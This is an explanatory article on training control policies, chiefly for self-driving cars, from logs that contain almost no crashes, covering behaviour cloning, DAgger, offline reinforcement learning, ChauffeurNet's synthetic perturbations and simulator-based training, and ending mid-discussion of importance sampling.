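# Learning control policies from records that contain almost no disasters

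## Why records contain so few disasters, and what a learner can infer from them

Engineers can build a control system, such as a program that steers a car, sets a drug dose or regulates a furnace, from records of people doing the same job. These records, called logs, list the situations people faced, the actions they took and what followed. Training on a log produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation and is now usually a neural network. Most people in these logs are competent, so a log can run to thousands of hours and contain hardly any crashes, fatal errors or breakdowns. The policy still has to work in a world where those things happen.

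The simplest way to get a policy from a log is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning (learning from demonstrations). The policy learns to copy the recorded action in each recorded situation. In offline reinforcement learning, designers instead define a score, such as patient survival or fuel saved, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest long-run score using only the fixed log. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the people in the log, the policy must do something they did not do, and the log has no record of how that would have turned out.

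How well anyone can answer such a question depends on the log's support, the set of situation and action pairs that it contains often enough to learn from. An ordinary driving log supports braking gently for a red light, but probably not swerving at 70 mph on ice.

Offline methods appeal to people in dangerous fields because nobody has to experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that the data can come from logging a system's normal operation, without changing how anyone makes decisions. But disasters are rarest during normal operation, so these logs contain few of them.

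### Why failures go missing

Failures drop out of logs for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart:

- Failures are rare. Most drivers never have a fatal crash.
- Experts avoid the situations that lead to failures. A good driver slows down well before the icy bend, so the log contains no skid.
- Someone intervenes. A safety driver grabs the wheel a second before the collision, and the log shows a near miss at worst.
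- People cut failed recordings short or throw them away. A robot operator drops the cup, deletes the take and starts again.

Rarity is, in principle, the least troublesome of these, because a longer log will eventually contain the event. A longer log helps much less with avoidance, because the same experts keep avoiding the same situations. After an intervention, the log still shows the approach to the danger, but not what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Deletion is worse in one respect, because it removes failures that did happen and so makes the actions that led to them look safer than they were.

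Super Mario Bros. provides a clear example of avoidance. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to play the game by copying a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The trained policy sometimes came too close and got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner had never been in that position and so had never demonstrated how to leave it. More demonstrations did not help because the planner kept jumping early.

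### The arithmetic of rarity

Take a log of 1,440 hours of driving, which is 60 days and nights without a stop. At an average of 25 mph it covers 36,000 miles. The latest official US rate, for January to June 2026, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026* (NHTSA is the federal road-safety agency). The expected number of deaths in the log is therefore

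36,000 × 1.02 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00037.

About one in 2,700 logs of this size would contain a death. Using the slightly higher full-year rate for 2025, 1.10 in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, changes the result only to 0.0004.

A driving log with no deaths can be used to estimate an upper limit on the death rate per mile. If each mile carries an independent chance p of a death, the chance of n miles in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When n trials produce no events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n.

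After 36,000 miles without a death, the rule gives an upper bound of one death every 12,000 miles, or about 8,300 per 100 million miles, which is about 8,000 times the national rate. Showing with the same confidence that a driver is no worse than the US average would take about 294 million miles without a death, or more than 1,300 years of continuous driving at 25 mph.

Deaths are the extreme case. Scrapes, hard braking and near misses are far more common, and a log can contain a fair number of them. But even a very long clean record bounds only the failure rate of the people who did the driving, which the formula doesn't make clear. The bound doesn't apply to a policy trained on their log, because the policy is a different driver with no miles of its own.

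The problem is worse when some situations can be reached only through a particular sequence of actions. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calculates how many recorded episodes a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy when it cannot choose what to try. With A possible actions, S possible situations and episodes of H steps, the number grows as A raised to the power of S − 1 or H, whichever is smaller. With two actions, 20 steps and 21 situations, that is 2²⁰, or about a million, before accounting for how accurate the result should be. This assumes the data were collected using the best possible fixed rule. Careful professionals fall far short of that rule because they repeat the same few sequences.

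### How small errors compound

A policy that copies experts very well could still go wrong, because its own actions determine what it sees next. If it lets the car drift 30 centimetres to the left, it sees a view of the road that the expert never had.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a clone can do. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a wrong action in a situation drawn from the expert's own runs, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The clone's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At any step the clone errs with probability ε. After an error it may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε guarantees nothing, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. The first error therefore spoils about T/2 steps on average.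 With T chances to make that error, the expected extra cost is around T × ε × T/2, which is T²ε up to a constant.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 10. If one error did not lead to others, the expected number of errors would be Tε, or 0.1. The bound is therefore a hundred times the damage that the test score on expert data would suggest. Ross and colleagues note that it cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the cost grows this fast.

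Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. That policy does the task itself, mistakes included, while the software records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert goes through those situations and marks, for each, what the right action would have been.
4. The newly labelled situations join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
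5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In cloning, the error rate ε applies to the situations the expert reaches. After enough rounds of DAgger, it applies to those the policy itself reaches, so it still holds after a mistake. This lowers the bound to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound in the example returns to about 0.1.

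If the expert cannot correct a mistake, u can be as large as T, and uTε is again T²ε. This is the important case for disasters, since even the best driver cannot recover a car that has gone off a cliff. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the same quantity a recoverability parameter and also conclude that, in the worst case, the standard guarantee for interactive learning is no better than the old one for cloning.

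Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller learned to copy a human's steering from the screen image. Plain cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the learned policy kept the kart from ever falling off.

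In the game, a fall does no harm because the software puts the kart back in the middle of the track. On a real road, step 2 means letting a half-trained policy drive toward the edge to find out what the edge looks like. Levine and colleagues rule out the medical equivalent, treating patients with a partly trained policy. DAgger can let the expert keep control for a share of the steps and hand over more in each round. This reduces early mistakes, but while the expert is in control, the runs stay closer to situations the log already covers. If the handover is too slow, learning slows too, as happened in the Mario tests.

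The T² figure is a worst case, and later results differ on how much task length matters. Foster and colleagues showed that growth is only linear in T when cloning is trained with the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the same rule applies at every step and the model can represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone worse relative to the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong effect of task length on cloning, and a weaker one on DAgger, in tasks where the learner sees only part of the situation. It attributes the effect mainly to models that cannot represent what the expert does, and less to a shortage of data. Real drivers and doctors respond to things that no sensor records, so learners outside the laboratory probably often see only part of the situation too.

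Learning from records is harder when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, simple policy can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even when the system damps out disturbances on its own. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid this exponential growth.

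For systems that are stable on their own, more complex policies help. A common approach is for the policy to commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives worst-case growth over T steps of 2^T for single actions and (k + 1)^(T/k) for blocks of k actions. Over 20 steps, that is about a million for single actions and roughly 1,300 for blocks of five.

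Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning also works if the expert's data are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. Safe records of skilled people repeating the same smooth motion have very little of this spread.

### Two worlds, one log

Errors take a policy into states outside the support of the recorded data. What happens in those states is a separate question, and no amount of data from the same source can answer it.

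Suppose a plant has a relief valve that operators never open at high pressure. Opening it might be harmless, or it might burst a tank and kill people. The operators behave the same way in either case, so ten years of logs would be identical. Because the log is equally likely under both hypotheses, Bayes' rule implies that reading it leaves the odds between them unchanged, as would reading another ten years of logs.

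*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives a small formal example of this with three situations, A, B and C. From A the policy can go left to B, where the logged result is good, or right to C. In C one action is as good as anything in B and the other is very bad, but which is which differs between two possible worlds. The log contains no actions taken in C, so a learner that goes right has to guess. Going left is as good as going right and guessing correctly, so a sensible learner goes left. But a standard algorithm without added caution may go right even with infinite data, because both routes have the same best-case value.

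*Hybrid RL* (2022) uses nearly the same three situations to explain why purely offline methods fail, and it proposes letting the learner try actions for itself. That helps little when the learner controls a valve and a wrong action could kill people.

Operators don't act at random, so the fact that nobody ever opened the valve can be evidence that opening it is a bad idea. Suppose an operator would open it for convenience on one shift in a thousand if opening it were harmless, but never if it were fatal. The chance of 3,000 shifts without an opening is then 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, if opening it is harmless and 100% if it is fatal. The log is therefore about 20 times as likely if opening the valve is fatal. This ratio depends on the assumption about the operators. If a company rule forbids opening the valve in either case, the ratio drops back to 1 to 1. Choosing between these assumptions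 requires knowledge of the plant beyond what is in the log.

Ordinary statistical software gives no warning when the data lack adequate support for an estimate. Statisticians call adequate support positivity, and *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) illustrates its absence with a hospital programme that only tertiary hospitals, the large specialist centres, had adopted. A regression across all hospitals returns an effect of 0 per 1,000. This figure describes only the tertiary hospitals, but the output doesn't show this, so a reader could conclude that the programme is useless everywhere.

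*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) distinguishes a structural gap, where a combination never occurs in the population, from a practical one, where it occurs but the sample contains too few cases. More data fills the practical gap. According to the paper, gaps also multiply as the number of variables increases. This is discouraging for a policy that takes in camera images, which contain many variables.

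### Implicit caution and brittle ignorance

One response is pessimism, which here means the design rule that an offline learner should assume a bad outcome for whatever the log does not cover. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice among options of unknown quality. Suppose a log shows one treatment succeeding in 700 of 1,000 cases and another in 2 of 2. A learner that compares average success rates picks the second, because its rate is 100%. A pessimistic learner calculates a range for each rate and picks the treatment whose range has the higher lower end. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives 95% intervals of about 0.66 to 0.74 for the first treatment and 0.04 to 1 for the second, so the pessimistic learner picks the first.

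For tasks with many steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the learner estimates the long-run value of each action and subtracts a penalty that grows as the data get sparser. The resulting policy tends to avoid regions where the data are uninformative, and Jiang and Xie show that, under the right conditions, it scores nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. However, it misses any good options in the regions it avoids.

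Behaviour cloning and many other methods trained on safe records have no such penalty. How the resulting policies behave near a danger is an open question, with two opposed hypotheses.

Implicit caution is the hypothesis that a policy trained on safe records stays safe because it stays close to the behavior in them. Under this hypothesis, the policy copies actions such as braking early or closing a valve without representing what they prevent, and it never gets close enough to the danger for that to matter.

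Brittle ignorance is the hypothesis that a policy trained on records with almost no disasters behaves arbitrarily once it nears a danger absent from those records. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the technical basis for this worry, which is that a good fit to expert data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories. Elsewhere, the network still produces an action, but training has not constrained which one.

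Distinguishing implicit caution from brittle ignorance requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, preferably starting the policy a little off course. An open-loop test, which compares the policy's outputs with the record, cannot separate the two hypotheses because both predict a good score. If the policy is implicitly cautious, it should return to course or stop safely and stay close to the logged situations even on long runs, and adding examples of failure to its training should change little. If the policy is brittle and ignorant, its failures should cluster where the log is thin, and two policies trained on the same log may behave quite differently there. More hours of safe operation should not help in that case, but recovery data, meaning examples that start in or near a failure and show how to get out of it, should help a great deal.

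The kart results fit brittle ignorance, since more clean laps made no difference but labelled mistakes eliminated the falls. The Mario result is harder to classify because whether stopping is safe depends on the place. Standing motionless against an obstacle isn't reckless, and someone watching only for crashes might call it cautious, but stopping a car on a level crossing is dangerous.

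## ChauffeurNet: a driving model trained on invented collisions

Recordings of good human driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. This was already a problem for ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. He warned that learning from a human driver would be harder, because the network would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

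Pomerleau solved this in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* by using software to shift and rotate each camera frame. This made 14 more frames, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new frame, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the spot the driver was heading for. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 mph, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 mph. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, describes a version that used only sideways shifts, in steps of 0.25 metres.

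The altered frames showed a van out of position, but no collisions. Almost thirty years later, engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, invented collisions too and trained a driving model on them.

### Sixty days of driving and no crashes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) wanted to clone expert drivers well enough to control a real car. Their log had about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving, the same size as the log in the arithmetic of rarity above. That is about five examples per second, so many must have been nearly identical. The log left out highways and long standstills, and it contained no real collisions. They wrote that the idea of avoiding collisions therefore "is implicit and will not generalize well". Waymo's blog post about the project, *Learning to Drive*, explains that the gap exists because nobody wants expert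 drivers to climb curbs or nearly crash just to show a network how to recover.

ChauffeurNet's input is a stack of pictures showing the scene from above, rather than camera images. A separate perception system finds the other road users, and software draws the pictures, each 400 by 400 pixels and covering 80 by 80 metres. Some show the lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and planned route. Others show vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes, and the car's own positions over the last eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network outputs its intended path for the next two seconds as ten points, 0.2 seconds apart. A conventional controller turns that path into steering and braking.

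Drawings make it much easier to invent data. To move a car half a metre in a drawing, the software only has to move a rectangle, whereas with a photograph someone has to work out what the camera would have seen from the new position.

### How a model can copy its own past

The trail of dots also created a problem. In the log, a car approaching a stop sign is usually slowing down already, so a network can predict the rest of the stop from the trail and ignore the sign. This works well on recorded driving. When the network drives, however, its own earlier actions produce the trail. If it hasn't started to slow down, the trail shows no slowing, and the network runs the stop sign.

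Researchers call this the copycat problem, or sometimes the inertia problem. Bansal and colleagues reduced it with past-motion dropout. In half of the training examples, they deleted the trail of past positions and left only the car's current one, so the network had to look elsewhere in the scene for the reason to brake. ALVINN had needed a similar trick. One of its inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image, and Pomerleau filled that input with random values early in training so that the network couldn't just copy it to the output.

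Logs without disasters probably make the copycat problem worse. On most ordinary roads the next second looks much like the last one, so a policy that copies the previous action is nearly always right. It is wrong when something changes suddenly, which rarely happens to careful drivers.

### Inventing the crashes

The software invents a mistake by altering a recorded stretch of driving. It keeps the start and end points but moves the midpoint, which is the car's current position, by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres along each axis. It also turns the car by up to 60 degrees, then fits a smooth path through the three points. The first half of the new path swerves away from the recorded one, and the second half returns to it.

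The software discards paths with impractically tight curves, but it keeps those that hit another road user or leave the road. Each invented example counts a tenth as much as a real one, because otherwise the model might learn to swerve.

Bansal and colleagues also changed what the model was training to do. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. In plain cloning, the loss measures only the difference from the recorded driving. They added environment losses, which penalise certain outcomes whatever the driver did. The collision loss, for each future moment, is

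L = (1 / WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where the sum runs over all the pixels in a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high. B(x, y) is the probability, according to the model, that its own car will cover that pixel. Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user covers the pixel and 0 if not.

Suppose the model plans a path that would take its two-metre-wide car one metre into the side of a parked van. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the overlap is 5 × 10 = 50 pixels. If B is 0.8 in each pixel, the sum is 40 and the loss is 40 / 160,000, or 0.00025. A path that clears the van has a loss of zero, so training pushes the planned path away from the van. The off-road loss is calculated the same way, but replaces Obj with a map of everything that isn't road.

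When the model trains only on the original log, the collision loss soon stops having any effect. The recorded drivers never hit anyone, so once the model has learned to predict paths close to theirs, the overlap is zero in practically every example. The invented collisions keep the overlap above zero in some examples throughout training, so the loss continues to have an effect. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) makes the general point that a model that scores actions needs examples from both sides of a boundary to learn where the boundary is.

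But the invented collisions also make the losses conflict. In those examples, the path to copy runs into another car, so the imitation losses train the model to follow that path while the collision loss trains it to avoid the crash. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this through imitation dropout, which switches off the imitation losses in a random half of the examples, leaving only the environment losses.

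### Five models in a simulator

They compared five models in closed-loop tests, with 20 variations of each situation. M0 was a plain clone apart from past-motion dropout. All five models stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed straight and curved lanes. The differences appeared in harder situations:

| Model | Training | Parked car ahead | Approaching a bend off-centre and at an angle |
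|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Cloning with past-motion dropout | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it | Never recovered |
| M1 | M0 plus invented swerves | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in the slower half of the runs |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | Hit it about half the time | Recovered in the slower half of the runs |
| M3 | M2 with the imitation losses at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always recovered |
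| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Hit it in 10% of runs | Always recovered |

The results from the bend are what we would expect from brittle ignorance. After training on sixty days of good driving, M0 did not return to its lane from any of the 20 starting positions, and adding recovery data immediately made a large difference. M0 is also hard to call cautious, because it drove into the parked car in about half of the runs, though the runs in which it stopped behind the car and stayed there could be a sign of implicit caution.

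The parked-car results also show that adding failures to the data isn't enough. M1, M2 and M3 all trained on invented collisions, and M2 and M3 also had the collision loss, yet they crashed about as often as the plain clone. Only M4 did much better, and it is unclear why, because M3 and M4 give imitation the same average weight. M3 applies half the weight to every example, while M4 applies the full weight to half of them.

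Chance may account for part of the gap. M4's 10% is two crashes in 20 runs, and some runs began too fast to leave enough time to steer around the car. M4's perfect score at the bend is also weak evidence of how often it would fail. By the rule of three, 20 random trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%, and these trials weren't random.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether M4 was responding to the right things by running 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly in all of them. In Waymo's demonstration, for example, the car stopped at a sign and drove on when the engineers removed the sign from the drawing. This is good evidence that past-motion dropout worked for common features of the road, but not that it worked for rare ones.

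### The better driver with the worse score

M0 had a lower open-loop error than M4 on 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, meaning that its predicted points were closer to where the human had gone. An engineer choosing a model by this score would have picked M0, even though M0, unlike M4, couldn't get back into its lane.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, which compared a cloned steering policy with two trained in simulators. The cloned policy had the lowest average error on recorded driving, at 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In closed-loop tests that started slightly off-centre, however, it settled into a good position in its lane in 5 of 24 cases, while the other two did so in all 24.

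Part of the trouble is that a change of speed within the lane can produce a larger error than swerving off the road, as KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a self-driving research group, points out. A car that keeps to its lane but travels 2 metres per second slower than the human did is 8 metres from the recorded position after four seconds. A car that has swerved 3 metres onto the pavement is only 3 metres from that position, so it gets the better score.

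An open-loop test can reveal the problem if its examples include mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues measured the error on invented swerves, M0 did worse than M1. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the best models now score above 90 on NAVSIM-v1, a newer, widely used benchmark that never tests recovery because it starts from positions the human driver really reached. NAVSIM-v2 applies an idea similar to the swerve test by adding a second stage, with images rendered from positions off the recorded path. Scores from NAVSIM's short simulations match full closed-loop performance far better than open-loop errors do, according to the summary of a September 2026 talk in KE:SAI's *Talks*.

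### Where M4 still went wrong

When M4 came up behind a slow car, it was too aggressive about passing, and in two of the 20 runs it grazed the left edge of the road. M3 did better in this situation. Bansal and colleagues saw the same problem with M4 in other new and rare situations. M4 also got stuck at times while edging around obstacles at low speed, and it sometimes planned turns too wide for the road. It couldn't handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and Bansal and colleagues thought fixing this would take more data. Its view of 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side was too short for some merges.

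Imitation dropout may have caused the aggression. Human drivers in the log mostly wait behind a slow car, and a model that copies them also waits, even if it hasn't learned what could go wrong. Imitation dropout removes the pressure to copy them from half of the examples and leaves the model with penalties for hitting things or leaving the road. M3 always kept some of that pressure, which fits its better result. With so few runs this is only a guess, but it would mean that M0 picked up some implicit caution by copying, and that M4 lost part of it in exchange for being able to recover.

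Waymo tried M4 in a minivan on its private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. On its road cars, the company kept using a planner that combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. Bansal and colleagues conceded that their model was not yet fully competitive with such planners. They expected the biggest improvements to come from thoroughly exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Waymo added in its post that this would require accurate models of how other road users behave.

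### What an invented swerve leaves out

ChauffeurNet's perturbations cover the failures its designers had in mind, in which the car is slightly out of place and pointing the wrong way. Moving the model's own car by half a metre doesn't reproduce disasters that begin with a burst tyre, an icy road, or a child running out from behind a van, and the model has no way to detect that these are missing from its training.

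Even a lot of practice at avoiding obstacles may not carry over to new ones. The KE:SAI talks describe Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in the CARLA driving simulator with objects and situations that the models had not encountered. The leading models did much worse on the unfamiliar routes. Some of their obstacle avoidance was memorised, and they ignored new obstacles.

Another limitation is that other road users in an invented scene don't react to ChauffeurNet's car. If the software makes it swerve toward the next lane, the car in that lane continues along its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake, sound the horn or swerve as well. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem. A model trained this way can learn to stay out of other cars' recorded paths, but it can't learn what they would do if it got in their way, which matters a great deal when merging. Other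 road users also kept to their recorded movements in ChauffeurNet's simulated drives through real logs.

The source of the recovery example also matters. In DAgger, an expert looks at the mistake and says what to do. ChauffeurNet generates the recovery with a curve-fitting routine, and ALVINN used a simple steering formula. After a half-metre drift on an empty road, any smooth curve back will do, but such a curve may be wrong if there is a cyclist between the car and its original path. The collision loss can discourage the model from following that curve, but it doesn't supply a better one.

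### Practising recovery since 2025

Newer driving models often work directly from camera images, so their developers have to produce the view from a place where the camera never was, rather than just move a rectangle. *RAP* (2025), for instance, moves the car off its recorded path and re-renders the scene with simple 3D graphics. It reports more than 500,000 additional training examples from this and other changes of viewpoint.

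Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai went further and let the policy make its own mistakes in a simulator built from real recordings. Whenever the policy drifts, a second model supplies the correction. It is given the human driver's position a few seconds later, so it can work out how to get back there. The method is close to DAgger but uses a trained model instead of a human expert.

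One of their two simulators is a modern counterpart to ALVINN's shifted frames. It uses an estimate of the distance to each point in the picture to redraw the scene from a new position, usually within 4 metres of the original. The redrawn pictures contain flaws that grow with the distance from the original camera, and the policy learned to use them to determine which way to steer. Those flaws don't exist on a real road. Goff and colleagues limited the policy's reliance on them by adding noise that restricts how much information from the image can reach the steering part of the network. Their other simulator is a neural network that generates video of the road ahead instead of redrawing recorded pictures.

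Both policies later steered real cars in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. Over about two months, 500 users had the system switched on for 48% to 52% of the distance they drove. This shows that recovery practice in simulation can transfer to the road, at least for keeping to a lane and changing lanes. It provides little evidence about crashes, because a conventional cruise control system handled the speed and a human driver was still responsible.

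In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer successor to ChauffeurNet's invented swerves. They started from 100,000 real scenes and moved the car by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres forward or back. Then they rendered what its cameras would have seen and had software drive on from the new position. Adding these scenes to the training data raised their best model's score on NAVSIM-v2's hard test from 41.9 to 48.0 out of 100, and weaker models improved too. Much of the problem remains, since even a rule-based planner with perfect information about the scene scores only 51.3 on the same test.

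Three of their comparisons bear directly on ChauffeurNet's design:

- They tried two ways of choosing the correct path after a perturbation. One picked a human manoeuvre leading back to the recorded path, and the other let the rule-based planner find its own way. Returning to the record helped when there was little simulated data, but its benefits soon levelled off. The planner's more varied solutions went on helping.
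- They let simulated traffic react to the car. With 120,000 scenes of this kind, their best model scored 46.7, against 45.6 with 141,000 scenes in which other cars ignored it. That is a small gain, but it came from less data.
- For one type of model they dropped the example path in the simulated scenes and trained on the safety and progress scores alone. The result was about as good, at 48.0 against 47.7. When they did the same on real scenes without any simulated ones, the score fell from 41.9 to 38.8.

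The last comparison resembles imitation dropout and supports the argument about the fading collision loss. Penalties and scores can replace a human example when the training data includes varied mistakes, but not when the log is clean.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept perturbations that ended in a crash, whereas Tian and colleagues removed any that hit something or left the road, a difference that may matter for disasters. Tian and colleagues trained their model to get out of awkward positions, including near collisions, but started each scene while a crash could still be avoided.

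### The copycat problem today

The copycat problem persists even without the trail of dots. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the policy has no long record of its own movements, but it receives its current speed. In ordinary driving, that speed is enough to predict most of what comes next. A policy that relies on it tends to hold its speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

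KE:SAI withholds speed, which the network could rely on too heavily, until the network can manage without it. The network first learns to recognise the road and the objects on it, and receives the speed only in the second stage of training. In the third stage it also receives target points along the route. A policy can steer toward these while ignoring the road, so KE:SAI uses dropout again. Each of the three target points is missing with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) have none.

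The model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, only a quarter more than ChauffeurNet had. On six benchmarks it performs about as well as the best published models trained purely by imitation. This suggests that careful handling of the inputs can substitute for a good deal of data, although it does not add any disasters to the log.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested for the problem by taking 3,888 recorded scenes and giving the car new destinations, such as a left turn where the human had gone straight on, while keeping the first second of movement the same. Their imitation planner succeeded in 51% of cases with the original destinations and 21% with a mixture of original and new ones. The second figure is a little unfair to the planner, because it followed the path it thought most likely and ignored the destination.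 When it instead followed whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of cases.

The planner hit something in 16% of all runs, left the road in 9%, and did neither but never arrived in another 45%. Adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 50% and almost eliminated the runs that went nowhere, but collisions rose to 22% and off-road driving to 27%. Zhou and colleagues describe the combined method as safer, which these figures don't support. The simulator also caused some of the collisions, since even a replay of the human's own driving crashed in 18% of the original scenes once simulated traffic replaced the recorded cars. Still, the pattern is similar to M4's trouble with slow cars, in that a policy that copies less arrives more often but has more accidents.

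## Simulated crashes and the rare hazards that robotaxis still meet

Software created ChauffeurNet's collisions by bending recorded paths, so the model never trained on the results of its own bad decisions. Reinforcement learning in a simulator lets a policy learn from its own mistakes. The policy drives, software scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The policy can crash as many times as training requires without hurting anyone.

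### Penalties where the log is thin

A Waymo team tried this on a large scale in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), starting with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. In their simulator, the policy drives one car from the start of a scene while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

Training maximises the sum of two quantities:

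expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the human driver's recorded actions

The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. It applies only to situations in the log, so if the policy reaches one the human never encountered, only the reward guides it.

The reward consists of two penalties. The collision penalty is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. It is zero at a metre or more, −0.5 at half a metre and −1 on contact. The off-road penalty starts a metre inside the edge of the road and reaches its limit of −2 a metre outside it. Neither penalty covers traffic lights or lane markings, so the policy has to learn about those from the human examples.

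Most of the scenes are uneventful. To find the hard ones, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether Waymo's own planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove the scene again in simulation. People had labelled about 86,000 examples to train it. All the policies did best when they trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

| Policy | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures across all driving | Distance covered, compared with the human |
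|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

A failure is a scene with at least one collision or departure from the road. The two test sets came from different batches of recordings, so the failure columns can't be compared with each other.

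The combined policy had 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitation policies, and 55% fewer than the plain clone. Across all driving, however, imitation with practice in the simulator failed slightly less often. The combined policy also covered less ground, and some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made it cover more ground without much loss of safety.

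The clone trained on all the scenes failed in 5.1% of the harder half of the test scenes and in 9.7% of the hardest 1%. Some increase is expected because these scenes are harder for any policy, but the failure rate of a policy trained on penalties alone, without any human examples, rose only from 4.1% to 5.3%. The clone's failure rate rose more sharply in the scenes where examples of good driving are scarcest, which is some evidence that a lack of examples made it brittle.

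The recorded traffic affects these results too. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by type, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from the better imitator. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of the imitator's, another car ran into the policy's car while repeating its recorded movements. Replaying traffic also limits the dangers the policy can face. It can cause a crash by driving badly, but nobody else in the scene will do anything they didn't do in the recording.

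### Making dangerous moments common

Simulated traffic can be trained to reproduce other drivers' mistakes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) did this to test self-driving cars rather than to train them. In its simulator, the surrounding cars mostly behave as people do in large sets of recorded driving. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply.

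The difficulty is that a car tested in nasty traffic crashes far more often than it would on a real road. Feng and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives each crash a weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and crashᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's sequence of events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the nasty traffic.

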